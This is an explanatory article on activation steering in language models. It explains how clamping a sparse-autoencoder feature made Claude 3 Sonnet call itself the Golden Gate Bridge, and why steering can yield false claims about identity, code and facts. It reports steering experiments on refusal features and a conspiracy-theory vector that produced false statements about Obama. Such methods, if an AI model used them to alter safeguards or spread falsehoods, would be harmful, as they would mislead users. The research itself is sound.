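# Activation steering and sincere false claims of identity in language models

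## Holding one concept at a fixed strength inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the intermediate results of its calculations while it runs, leaving the prompt and the model's learned parameters unchanged. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a pattern of internal activity that tracked the Golden Gate Bridge and held its strength at ten times the highest recorded value. The model then called itself the bridge.

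An identity claim is a first-person statement of what the speaker is, such as "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This one was false, and nobody had asked for it. A claim is sincere if the speaker takes it to be true and puts it forward as true. Whether a false claim produced this way could count as sincere depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers changed, so this section describes the mechanism first.

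### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the string and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues steered in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), the list has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The formula in *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on steering several layers at once, is a plain sum:

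h(next) = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector that reaches a layer, and F(h) is what the layer computes and adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each token has its own, and the final value at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

F has two parts. A feedforward network works on one token's vector at a time, while attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens but not later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector at "bar" can't reflect which meaning is intended, because the words that settle the meaning come later. Steering one token's vector can therefore affect every later token but no earlier one.

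The numbers that the model computes during a run are its activations. The numbers that training fixed beforehand are its weights.

### Concepts as directions

A single entry in the residual stream rarely means much by itself. Most steering research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across all the entries in fixed proportions. The further a token's vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present at that token.

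A related idea, the superposition hypothesis, explains how a model could represent as many concepts as it seems to. A space of 1,600 dimensions has only 1,600 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. By using these nearly perpendicular directions, a model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

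These are hypotheses, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe the first as somewhat contested. Steering is evidence for it, because the hypothesis predicts that pushing a model along a supposed bridge direction will make bridges appear in the output. But such a result doesn't show that every concept works this way.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers don't know in advance which directions matter, but they can find candidates by training a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, on unlabeled activations. It learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features.

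Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They used activations only from the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this took less compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

The encoder, the first half of the network, takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature i:

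fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The product eᵢ · x measures how far x points along a learned direction eᵢ, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The "max" turns anything negative into zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Each dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes, b is a constant vector, F is the number of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. "The Golden Gate Bridge direction" refers to one of the dᵢ.

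Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)·‖d_F‖)

The first term grows as the copy becomes less accurate. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with feature activity, so training favors good copies that use few features. λ sets the weight of this penalty (Anthropic used 5). Each feature's strength is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise the network could make every strength tiny and every direction enormous, and get the same copy with almost no penalty.

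The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is enough to be useful but leaves up to about a third uncaptured. Roughly 65% of the largest dictionary's features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so only about 12 million were active in that sample.

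Features come without labels, so researchers read the texts that activate each one and decide what those texts have in common. This was easy for feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, because Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco sights. The feature also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Whether such a label ever captures everything a feature does is still an open question.

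### Clamping, step by step

Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues did it as follows.

1. Run the model as usual up to the middle layer, which gives a vector x for each token.
2. Pass x through the autoencoder to get the feature strengths and the reconstruction x̂. Keep the part that the autoencoder missed, the error e = x − x̂.
3. In the list of feature strengths, overwrite the chosen one with a fixed number α. Leave the others as they are.
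4. Decode the edited list into a new reconstruction and add e back to it, unaltered.
5. Give the result to the next layer and let the rest of the model run normally.

They applied this to every input at every token position, including the user's question and each token of the reply as the model generates it. Jørgensen and Hansen do the same, including even the special token that marks the start of a text.

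Since the decoder only adds things up, almost everything cancels, and the whole procedure reduces to one line:

x(new) = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) · dᵢ

The vector moves along a single direction, by the gap between the value that the researcher wants and the value that was there already.

Restoring the error is important because the later layers would otherwise receive only the reconstruction, which can lack up to a third of the variation, and any odd behaviour might be due to that loss. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) treat this step as optional in their formal definition, but they included it in their own experiments. When the error is restored, fixing a feature at α does not change the model's computation if the feature is already at exactly α.

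Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value, whereas the simpler practice of adding a constant shifts whatever value is already there. If a feature's highest natural value is 4.77 and its direction has length one, clamping it to 8 holds it at about 1.7 times that maximum. Adding 8 instead gives a result that depends on the feature's existing value.

| Natural value at a token | Change when clamped to 8 | Value after clamping | Change when 8 is added | Value after adding |
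|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (silent) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 4.77 (natural maximum) | 3.23 | 8 | 8 | 12.77 |

Clamping and adding have the same effect on tokens where the feature was inactive. On other tokens, adding overshoots the target strength, most of all where the concept was already present. Clamping gives a token about the Golden Gate Bridge and a token about tax returns the same value for that feature, so from this layer on the feature no longer distinguishes them. Adding raises both values and preserves the difference between them.

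Setting α to zero switches the feature off. A negative α, which the encoder would never produce by itself, pushes the vector in the opposite direction.

### How hard to push

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic expressed steering strength as a multiple of a feature's highest value over the autoencoder's training data, and typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. They usually had to go outside the feature's natural range to get interesting results, and suspected this was because they changed one feature alone, whereas several related features would tend to rise together in ordinary text. The right strength varied from feature to feature. Too little had no visible effect, while at extremes of about 100 times the maximum the model produced gibberish and might repeat one token indefinitely. They clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, which puts the model in a state that ordinary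 text is unlikely to produce.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the announcement of a public demonstration that ran for 24 hours in May 2024, described the method as a "precise, surgical change". That is a fair description of what the researchers alter, but the effects can be broader. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature linked to refusing harmful requests in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. At their higher setting, the model refused 96% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, up from 58%. But the clamping also damaged abilities with no obvious connection to refusal. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, dropped from 68.8% to 36.0%, and its score on grade-school maths problems dropped from 82.5% to 35.6%. O'Brien and colleagues found no cases of the model refusing the exam questions, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

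### Adding a vector instead

Adding a vector is the older of the two techniques, and it doesn't require an autoencoder. Turner and colleagues ran a model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted one from the other. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the stream while the model processed an unrelated prompt. They reported that a vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, steered the topic successfully more than 90% of the time, against a baseline of about 2%.

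An autoencoder can also supply the vector. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the feature's maximum activation and a chosen coefficient, then stores the result. Because the same vector is added at every step, the autoencoder does not need to run while the model is writing. Clamping, however, requires the encoder to measure the feature at each token, because the size of the change depends on the feature's current value.

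Raw coefficients are a poor way to compare steering strength across models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives the average length of the residual vector at the steered layer as about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. An added vector of length 10 is more than a quarter of that average in the Llama model but well under 1% of it in the Qwen model. Strength is therefore informative only as a multiple of a reference value, such as the feature's natural maximum or the layer's typical activation.

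### Prompts, fine-tuning and weight editing

An easy way to make a language model turn every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge is to use a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message. The prompt changes only the input, so the weights stay the same and the activations change only as they would for any other text. The instruction also stays in the context, where the model can attend to it at every later token.

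Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. The new behaviour then persists in every conversation without a special prompt. Weight editing also changes the weights, but to alter something much narrower, such as a single fact. Turner and colleagues class it as a targeted kind of fine-tuning.

Clamping changes neither the text nor the model's weights, so when it stops, the original model computes the very next token. Anthropic drew the same contrast when it announced its demonstration, saying that the method did not involve asking the model to play-act.

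Clamping is not obviously the best of these methods in practice. The AxBench benchmark scores steered text on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features more carefully and brought clamping's score close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but it still scored lower than prompting the model.

Clamping can make a model claim to be a bridge without any instruction to do so. A system prompt that says "you are a bridge" would easily explain the claim, but a clamped model has no such prompt, and its weights, including whatever they encode about bridges and about the model itself, are exactly as training left them. Once the model has written a sentence about being a bridge, however, every later token depends on that sentence much as it would on a prompt, so the clamp and the model's own earlier words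 both influence what it writes.

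## What models say they are when a landmark's feature is clamped

The model claimed to be a bridge when Templeton and colleagues tested whether the name they had given the bridge feature, 34M/31164353 in their notation, also described its effect on the model's output. They clamped the feature in conversations where it would normally have been inactive and read the replies.

### The question about physical form

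In one of those conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, the model was asked "what is your physical form?" Its usual kind of answer was "I have no physical form, I am an AI model". With the feature clamped at ten times its maximum, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…" (ellipses in the original).

Clamping the landmark's feature replaced the model's true self-description with a false one. In another experiment from the same project, clamping a feature for AI assistants to a negative value made the model say it was human, so the false description doesn't have to involve a landmark.

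Templeton and colleagues labeled the bridge feature using example texts from public collections of web pages and books, which contained none of the human-and-assistant conversations used to fine-tune Claude. Those texts showed what the feature responded to in ordinary writing, but not how it behaves when an assistant is describing itself.

Clamping the bridge feature also affects related features. Anthropic found that its nearest neighbours include features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. The directions of neighbouring features partly overlap, so a push along the bridge direction is also a smaller push along each neighbour's direction. That may be why users of the public version got so much fog and coastline along with the bridge.

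### Mentioning a bridge, resembling one and being one

Later the same week, Anthropic put a clamped Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if users asked how to spend $10. If they asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic also said that if users asked the model what it imagined it looked like, it would "likely" tell them that it imagined it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge.

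Most of these replies, including the toll and the love story, only mention the bridge in an answer about something else, though people often retell all this as "Claude thought it was a bridge". Simon Willison got several more such mentions when he tried Anthropic's demonstration while it was online. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog and keep the bridge accessible to pedestrians. Some of these replies are false about pelicans and pretzels, but none of them contains a claim about what the speaker is.

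Imagining a resemblance is closer to an identity claim but isn't one, since a person can imagine looking like a lighthouse without being wrong about anything. The question also prompts the comparison, because a model has to pick some appearance to answer it. The model claims outright to be the bridge only in its reply about physical form.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped a related feature, for transit infrastructure, at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They did not report the model claiming to be a bridge.

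A model can also mention a landmark without claiming to be it within a single conversation. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, the GitHub user riceissa (2024) posted a long exchange with the public version, which opened by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked "who are you?", it replied that it was Claude, an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic, that it was particularly fascinated by the bridge, and that it had no physical form. The user asked again later, during a game in which they had banned any mention of the bridge or the city. The model again said that it was Claude and had no physical form, but added that it could digitally recreate San Francisco's landmarks.

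Here the model twice gave the true answer that was missing from Anthropic's example, even though the clamp was strong enough to push the bridge or its surroundings into nearly every reply. It did make false statements about itself. When asked where it was, it eventually said it was on the Pacific coast, with the bridge rising to the west, which suggests that the speaker is something other than the bridge.

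Anthropic's announcement didn't state the steering strength, so the public version may not have run at the paper's setting. The questions were also worded differently. Even with the same setting and question, a second run can give a different reply because the software picks each token partly at random.

The evidence is thin. The paper gives a single example of the identity claim, the announcement paraphrases the model's replies, and users posted whatever they thought was worth posting. None of these sources reports how often the clamped model claimed to be the bridge across repeated runs. They show that clamping can produce the claim, which is enough to make it worth explaining, but not that a clamped Claude would usually make it.

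### The Eiffel Tower in a small open model

Outsiders can't rerun the demonstration because Claude's weights are private. In November 2025 an experimenter built the nearest equivalent with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. At layer 15 of 32, only feature 21,576 clearly tracked the tower, and its highest recorded value was 4.77.

The first attempts used an online steering tool, and the strength that worked depended on the question. When asked "Who are you?", the model presented itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When it was asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect, except perhaps a faint French flavour, and the tower appeared clearly only at 11. These too are individual replies, but anyone can download the model and test it again.

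The experimenter then measured the effect of strength more carefully. A second language model, GPT-OSS, graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of AxBench's three criteria. AxBench combines the grades into a harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any grade is zero, H counts as zero. The rule is deliberately harsh so that an answer that only mentions the tower over and over gets no credit.

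Across 50 prompts, low steering strengths barely changed the model's output. Over a narrow range of higher strengths, the model began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction following fell abruptly. At still higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as a repeated letter E. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's natural maximum.

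At that setting, on 400 new prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for concept inclusion, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. Its average harmonic mean was 0.44. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every response scored 1.67, with a fluency of 1.55.

Each answer is graded 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria, so the harmonic mean of its grades is either zero or at least 1. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the answers got a zero on at least one criterion. These zeros explain why the average is well below 1.0, the approximate harmonic mean of the three criterion averages. A transcript in which the model fluently calls itself a tower has been selected from the successes of a procedure that fails on more than half of ordinary requests.

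AxBench had reported a similar result for two of Google's Gemma models, with steering by autoencoder features scoring about 0.2 and prompting about 0.9. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Llama results because the models, concepts and autoencoders differ, but prompting scored higher in both cases.

All the Llama scores above come from adding a vector. Clamping the feature instead, at the same strength, put the tower into more answers without lowering fluency or instruction following. The experimenter guessed that clamping counteracts other features that suppress the tower, but nobody confirmed this. AxBench, by contrast, had found adding more effective than clamping in Gemma. A lower sampling temperature, which makes token choice less random, and a penalty on repeated words improved fluency.

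It is unclear why Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20, when Anthropic's examples used five to ten times a feature's maximum, which would be about 24 to 48 for the Llama feature. Perhaps a larger model can be disturbed more before its output breaks down. Multiples of a feature's maximum may also be a poor unit for comparing models. If the bridge feature's maximum was small relative to the typical activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, ten times that maximum could still be a moderate change. Checking this would require knowing the size of the maximum relative to the whole activation vector.

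The Llama experimenter steered eight tower features at once, spread over four layers, and got only a marginal improvement. This is some evidence against Anthropic's suspicion that it needed such high values because it changed only one feature. The eight features may have been near-duplicates, or the search may have missed the best combination of strengths, but one would expect a bigger gain if steering a single feature were the main issue.

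### Losing "I am an AI" without becoming anything else

To claim an identity like the bridge's, a model has to stop saying that it is an AI. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* counts how often models drop this disclaimer when asked about themselves.

Adding a vector for a feature whose strongest examples were AI disclaimers unexpectedly lowered a small Qwen model's disclaimer rate from 87.5% to 0% at the highest setting. At half that setting, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in a Gemma model, where pushing one feature in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" and the text stayed coherent by every measure in the paper.

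A falling disclaimer rate can also mean that the model has broken down. For another Qwen feature, the rate rose and fell in much the same way, but the paper attributes that pattern to breakdown alone. The usual automatic checks, which look for loops and abnormal lengths, would have missed some of this. They reported no degeneration in settings where the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal.

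In the bridge case, then, the disappearance of the true self-description doesn't show that a false one has taken over. The bridge reply is interesting because it is coherent and specific. To show that the bridge direction in particular produces it, one would also want a control that pushes the same model equally far in random directions. The paper includes that control for its own features. Random pushes reduced the variety of words by about a third, but they damaged unrelated tasks much less than the feature directions did.

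### Why the change is sudden

In the Llama sweep the tower was absent over a range of strengths and then appeared quickly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give an account of why steering might behave this way. They treat the model as if it were weighing two possibilities: either a concept c governs the answer or it doesn't. The quantity that matters is the log-odds, L, the natural logarithm of the probability of c divided by the probability of its alternative. Even odds give L = 0, and any value of L converts back to a probability:

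p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Their formula for L is a sum:

L = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The steering strength is m, and a is how strongly the concept responds to it. The log-odds with no steering and no examples is b, a large negative number for something the model would almost never say. N is the number of examples of the concept in the prompt, γ is their weight, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

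The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence to get the new odds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Examples in the prompt count as evidence, while steering changes the prior. The argument that steering changes the prior uses the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a concept is a direction d, and the log-odds of the concept rise linearly as a vector extends further along d. Adding m·d to the vector then raises the log-odds by m times the squared length of d, whatever the input, and this shift is the term a·m.

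The same shift in log-odds changes the probability by very different amounts depending on the starting point. Going from −8 to −6 raises the probability from 0.03% to about 0.2%, which nobody would notice in a handful of replies. Going from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%. So as the internal change grows steadily, the output seems to stay the same for a long time and then switch.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with five sets of questions about personas such as psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each question asked the model, yes or no, whether it would make a given statement. The prompt included up to 128 earlier answers that fit the persona, and the steering vector was the average difference between activations for the two kinds of answer. They fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the rest. Predictions and results correlated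 at 0.98 on average across the five sets, and at 0.97 for the number of examples needed to shift the model into the persona. Overall correlations were 0.97 or 0.98 for a Qwen model, a Gemma model and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The S-shaped curve is weaker evidence than it may seem. When a model chooses between two tokens, the probability of each is an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores, so anything that changes that difference steadily will produce the same curve. The better evidence is that the effects of steering and examples add together closely enough to predict combinations left out of the fit. Even this shows only that the sum describes the behaviour well. Bigelow and colleagues call L a belief, but L could predict yes-or-no answers without being a belief in any richer sense.

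The fit holds only over moderate steering strengths. Beyond them, the answers drift to 50%, no better than chance, even with a long run of examples. The formula describes averages over many prompts rather than individual replies. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, another small model. None of the experiments used autoencoder features or asked a model whether it was a landmark, so applying the formula to the bridge is an extrapolation.

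### A worked example

Suppose the question is "what is your physical form?" and the only possible answers are "AI model" and "bridge". The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let b = −8, so that the unsteered model says "bridge" about once in 3,000 runs. Let a = 1, with m measured in multiples of the feature's maximum. The question doesn't mention bridges, so the feature is inactive before clamping, and the clamp causes the entire shift toward "bridge".

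At m = 4, the log-odds of "bridge" are −4, which is a probability of 1.8%. At m = 8, the log-odds are zero, so "bridge" and "AI model" are equally likely. At m = 10, they are +2, and the model says "bridge" 88% of the time. A researcher who tested only m = 4 and m = 10 would see the usual answer switch from "AI model" to "bridge" and miss the gradual change in probability between them.

Bigelow and colleagues counted example answers placed in the prompt. A model's own earlier output is also part of its context, so for illustration we can count each earlier statement about being a bridge as one example. With γ = 2 and α = 0.5, one such statement adds 2 to the log-odds, and four together add 4.

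| Strength (multiple of maximum) | "Bridge", no earlier statements | After one earlier statement | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 6 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

In the row for 6, most conversations begin with the true answer. After one false answer, though, the next is about equally likely to be true or false, and after four, the model is nearly as likely to answer falsely as if the clamp had been set at 10 from the start. Two users of the same steered model could therefore hear it give opposite accounts of what it is. True answers can also reinforce themselves, since a model that has just called itself Claude has added evidence for "AI model" to the conversation. This may have helped the name persist in riceissa's conversation, though one transcript can't show it. Some models also retract a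 landmark claim in the next sentence, which this two-answer version doesn't capture.

The example also leaves out gibberish. In a real model, coherent answers become less likely as strength rises, so the bottom row might be unreachable. For "Who are you?" in Llama, the usable range ended by strength 11.

### Why a question about the self might flip first

In Llama, a steering strength of 8 changed what the model said it was but did not make it mention the tower in business advice. If that difference is real, the formula can describe it. With no examples, an answer flips when m = −b/a. In the theory, a is the same for every input, so the order in which answers flip depends on b, which reflects how unlikely the landmark answer was before steering.

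If b is closer to zero for questions about the self, one possible reason is that they contain fewer words that favour particular answers than most questions do. A request for business ideas contains words that favour shops, customers and costs, and thousands of sensible answers compete with the tower for a place in the reply. "What is your physical form?" contains almost nothing about who is answering, so the true answer has to come from what training taught the model about itself. The grammar also favours the landmark, because "my physical form is" calls for the name of a physical object, such as a bridge. An AI model has to reject the question's premise to answer truthfully.

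The evidence for this is weak. The Llama comparison rests on two questions, with one reply reported at each strength. It also compares an identity claim with a mention, and one may arise more easily than the other whatever the topic. The riceissa transcript points the other way, since the bridge came up easily in conversation but the answer to "who are you?" did not change. The 87.5% disclaimer rate in Qwen also suggests that training can make a self-description quite hard to change. The two self-questions may differ because "who are you?" has a rehearsed answer with a name in it, whereas "what is your physical form?" calls for an object and may leave more room for the bridge.

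None of these experiments tests the hypothesis, but a test on an open model would need few resources. Researchers could ask the same clamped model several questions about itself and several about other things, each a hundred times at every strength. They would count mentions, resemblances and identity claims separately, and record the proportion of gibberish. Fitting a and b for each question would then show whether questions about the self start closer to the tipping point or respond more strongly to steering. If a varied between questions, the assumption that steering shifts every input equally would be wrong for landmarks, however well it works for yes-or-no questions about personas.

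## False statements about code, arithmetic and facts produced the same way

The error in the bridge claim is hard to diagnose because the conversation contains no description of the model's body to compare the answer with. A question about a short computer program is easier to study because the program is in the prompt and anyone can work out what it does. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet on several questions of this sort, and the results help to separate two explanations of how a clamp produces a false statement.

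One explanation is misreading, in which the clamp changes the model's internal representation of the prompt and the later layers correctly compute an answer from the wrong representation. A bookkeeper makes the same kind of mistake by reading a smudged 1 as a 7 and then adding up the column correctly. The other explanation is word bias, in which the clamp makes certain words more likely and the model writes them even though its representation of the prompt hasn't changed.

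Both can happen in the same run, because the added vector has two routes to the output. A vector added to the residual stream halfway through is still part of the sum at the end, where it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. Let δ be the size of the change, d the feature's direction, and uₜ the direction the model uses to score token t. The direct effect on that token's score is then roughly

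δ · (uₜ · d)

The formula is only approximate, because the model rescales the stream before scoring. For a given δ, the amount it gives favours the same words whatever the prompt contains, which is pure word bias. But later layers also read the changed vector, and what they compute from it can depend on the rest of the prompt. Misreading can only happen through those layers. Some word bias may also happen through them, in which case the formula gives only part of the bias.

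### A product reported as a sum

One feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries responds to addition in code. It activates on the name of a function that adds numbers, and it depends on what the function does rather than how it is written. When Templeton and colleagues defined a function called "bar" that only called another function, the feature activated on "bar" if the other function added, but not if it multiplied.

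They then clamped this feature at five times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a program that defined a function returning x * y, called it with 1 and 2, and printed the result. Without the clamp, the model went through the code line by line and gave the correct answer, 2. With the clamp, it answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its arguments, 1 and 2.

The explanation fits the answer but contradicts the code, which contains a multiplication sign. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the clamp "tricked" the model into believing that it had to execute an addition. A simple preference for words like "sum" and "plus" wouldn't explain the 3, because the clamped concept is addition in general and 3 is the sum of these two numbers.

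I would count this as the best of the published examples for misreading, were it not for the choice of inputs.

A model might write 3 after 1 and 2 because it is the next number, without adding them. Inputs of 17 and 26 would make a better test, because their sum is 43 and their product is 442, and a model is unlikely to reach 43 by accident.

The clamped model's explanation also doesn't independently confirm that it had misread the function. The unsteered model explained the code before answering, whereas the clamped model answered first. Once it had written 3, any explanation had to account for that number, and adding 1 and 2 is the obvious way to get it. The clamp was still on while the model wrote the explanation, too.

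Even if the model misread the code, it's unclear what it misread. Clamping adds the addition direction but doesn't remove whatever represents multiplication, so the later layers probably received both signals, with the addition signal far stronger than usual. The model may have detected the multiplication sign and still added the numbers. Asking it to copy out the function would help test this. If it copied x * y correctly and still gave the sum, the error would be in how it interpreted the code.

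### Inventing an error and ignoring one

Another feature in the same dictionary responds to various mistakes in code. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions.

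With this feature set to three times its maximum, the model received a record of a Python session that defined a correct function for adding two numbers and ended by calling it on 1 and 2. Instead of 3, the model produced a false error message about using the plus sign on two integers, which Python allows.

The invented error message correctly quotes the line of code that supposedly failed, so the model could still reproduce the code. If it misread anything, it was whether the code would work. But word bias explains the result about as well. Python's error reports begin with the word "Traceback", and if the clamp made that word much more likely, the model could have written the rest from its ordinary knowledge of how such reports continue.

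Given the version with the misspelling, the unsteered model correctly predicted an error about an undefined name. With the feature clamped to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted 3, the output that the code would have given without the bug. It could have done this because it read "rihgt" as "right", or because it noticed the misspelling but had become very unlikely to write an error message, and a number was the obvious alternative.

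The most puzzling result came when Templeton and colleagues added ">>>", Python's marker for a new line of code, to the prompt. The clamped model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. This is odd if the model took the function to be working, because programmers usually redefine a function after it has failed, and the new version fixed exactly what was wrong with the old one. Perhaps some information about the bug survived the clamp. Alternatively, the model may have been repeating the session while the clamp made it less likely to repeat the error. Templeton and colleagues call the behaviour "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt, so this result can't show which explanation is right.

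The feature's name may also be misleading. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader objected that labels based on a feature's strongest examples can give false confidence, because the feature may respond to other things when it is only weakly active. This matters most for the negative clamp, which removes the feature's weak activity as well as the strong. If the weak activity helps the model read code in other ways, the model might ignore the bug because the clamp has damaged its processing more widely.

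### False facts in GPT-2-XL

In an earlier example with a much weaker model, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL at layer 23 using the difference between its activations on the phrase "Bush did 9/11 because" and on blank spaces. Given the opening "Barack Obama was born in", the unsteered model continued with Hawaii and the correct date. The steered model continued with "a secret CIA prison", followed by text blaming Obama for the survival of ISIS and for Hillary Clinton's election defeat.

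The added direction has nothing to do with Obama's birthplace. It most likely changed the kind of text the model was continuing, from an encyclopedia entry to a conspiracy theory. This effect goes beyond favoring a few words, because the model still supplied a place where the sentence needed one. But the model's stored information about where Obama was born need not have changed. GPT-2-XL was also continuing a sentence rather than answering a question, which makes it harder to treat the result as an assertion.

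Turner and colleagues also tried to install a specific false fact, using the difference between "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". Asked to continue a sentence about where people flock to see the tower, GPT-2-XL named the Vatican, then described Rome's buildings and St. Peter's without returning to the tower. In two other runs with the same vector, it named Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans. These answers look more like loose association than a simple replacement of one location with another, which would be expected to produce Rome each time. However, GPT-2-XL is a poor test of consistency, since even without steering it claimed that the tower was also known as the Arc de Triomphe.

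These examples were also selected. For each demonstration, Turner and colleagues showed the most compelling of three pairs of completions, and left out one of their 12 most promising vectors because its first three results were unimpressive.

For their larger measurements, Turner and colleagues used a vector for weddings. Across 500 documents, the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly wedding words, as word bias predicts. The vector barely changed the model's performance on nearly 30,000 sentences testing general knowledge, so steering can favour a topic without making a model generally worse at recalling facts. But the researchers did not examine the effects on reasoning, where a misreading would be easiest to detect.

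They did test one crude form of misreading, in which the steered model behaves as though the steering word were in the prompt. They compared adding the wedding vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On sentences about weddings, both methods lowered perplexity, to 0.875 of its original value for the vector and 0.890 for the word. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged at 0.994, while the extra word raised it to 1.132. The side effects should have been the same if the vector worked just like an extra word, so the result is evidence against this form of misreading, but not against subtler ones, such as taking a product for a sum.

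### Tests that could separate misreading from word bias

A model that has misread a program should make mistakes that follow from the misreading. If it mistakes multiplication for addition, it should report 10 for inputs of 5 and 5, and deny that an input of zero always gives zero. A bias toward certain words gives no particular reason to expect those answers. The table applies this test to the addition feature.

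| Test | Prediction if the model misreads | Prediction if the clamp only favours words | What the published examples cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the two inputs | The answer is always their sum | The answer doesn't reliably follow the sum | One pair of inputs, 1 and 2 |
| Reword the question or translate it | The same wrong account each time | Answers vary with which favoured words fit | One wording, in English |
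| Ask what follows from the answer | Consequences of addition | Consequences of multiplication, or a muddle | An explanation that fits the wrong answer |
| Clamp only the program's tokens, then release | The error can continue into the reply | The direct push disappears | No such test |

Consistency across languages would be weaker evidence than it seems. Many of Claude's features respond to the same concept in several languages, so a clamp might favour the French word for "sum" as well as the English one. Changing the inputs avoids this problem, because the correct sum changes while the clamp stays the same. The code-error feature activates on bugs in three programming languages, but the steering examples are all in Python, so the feature's breadth can't replace such a test.

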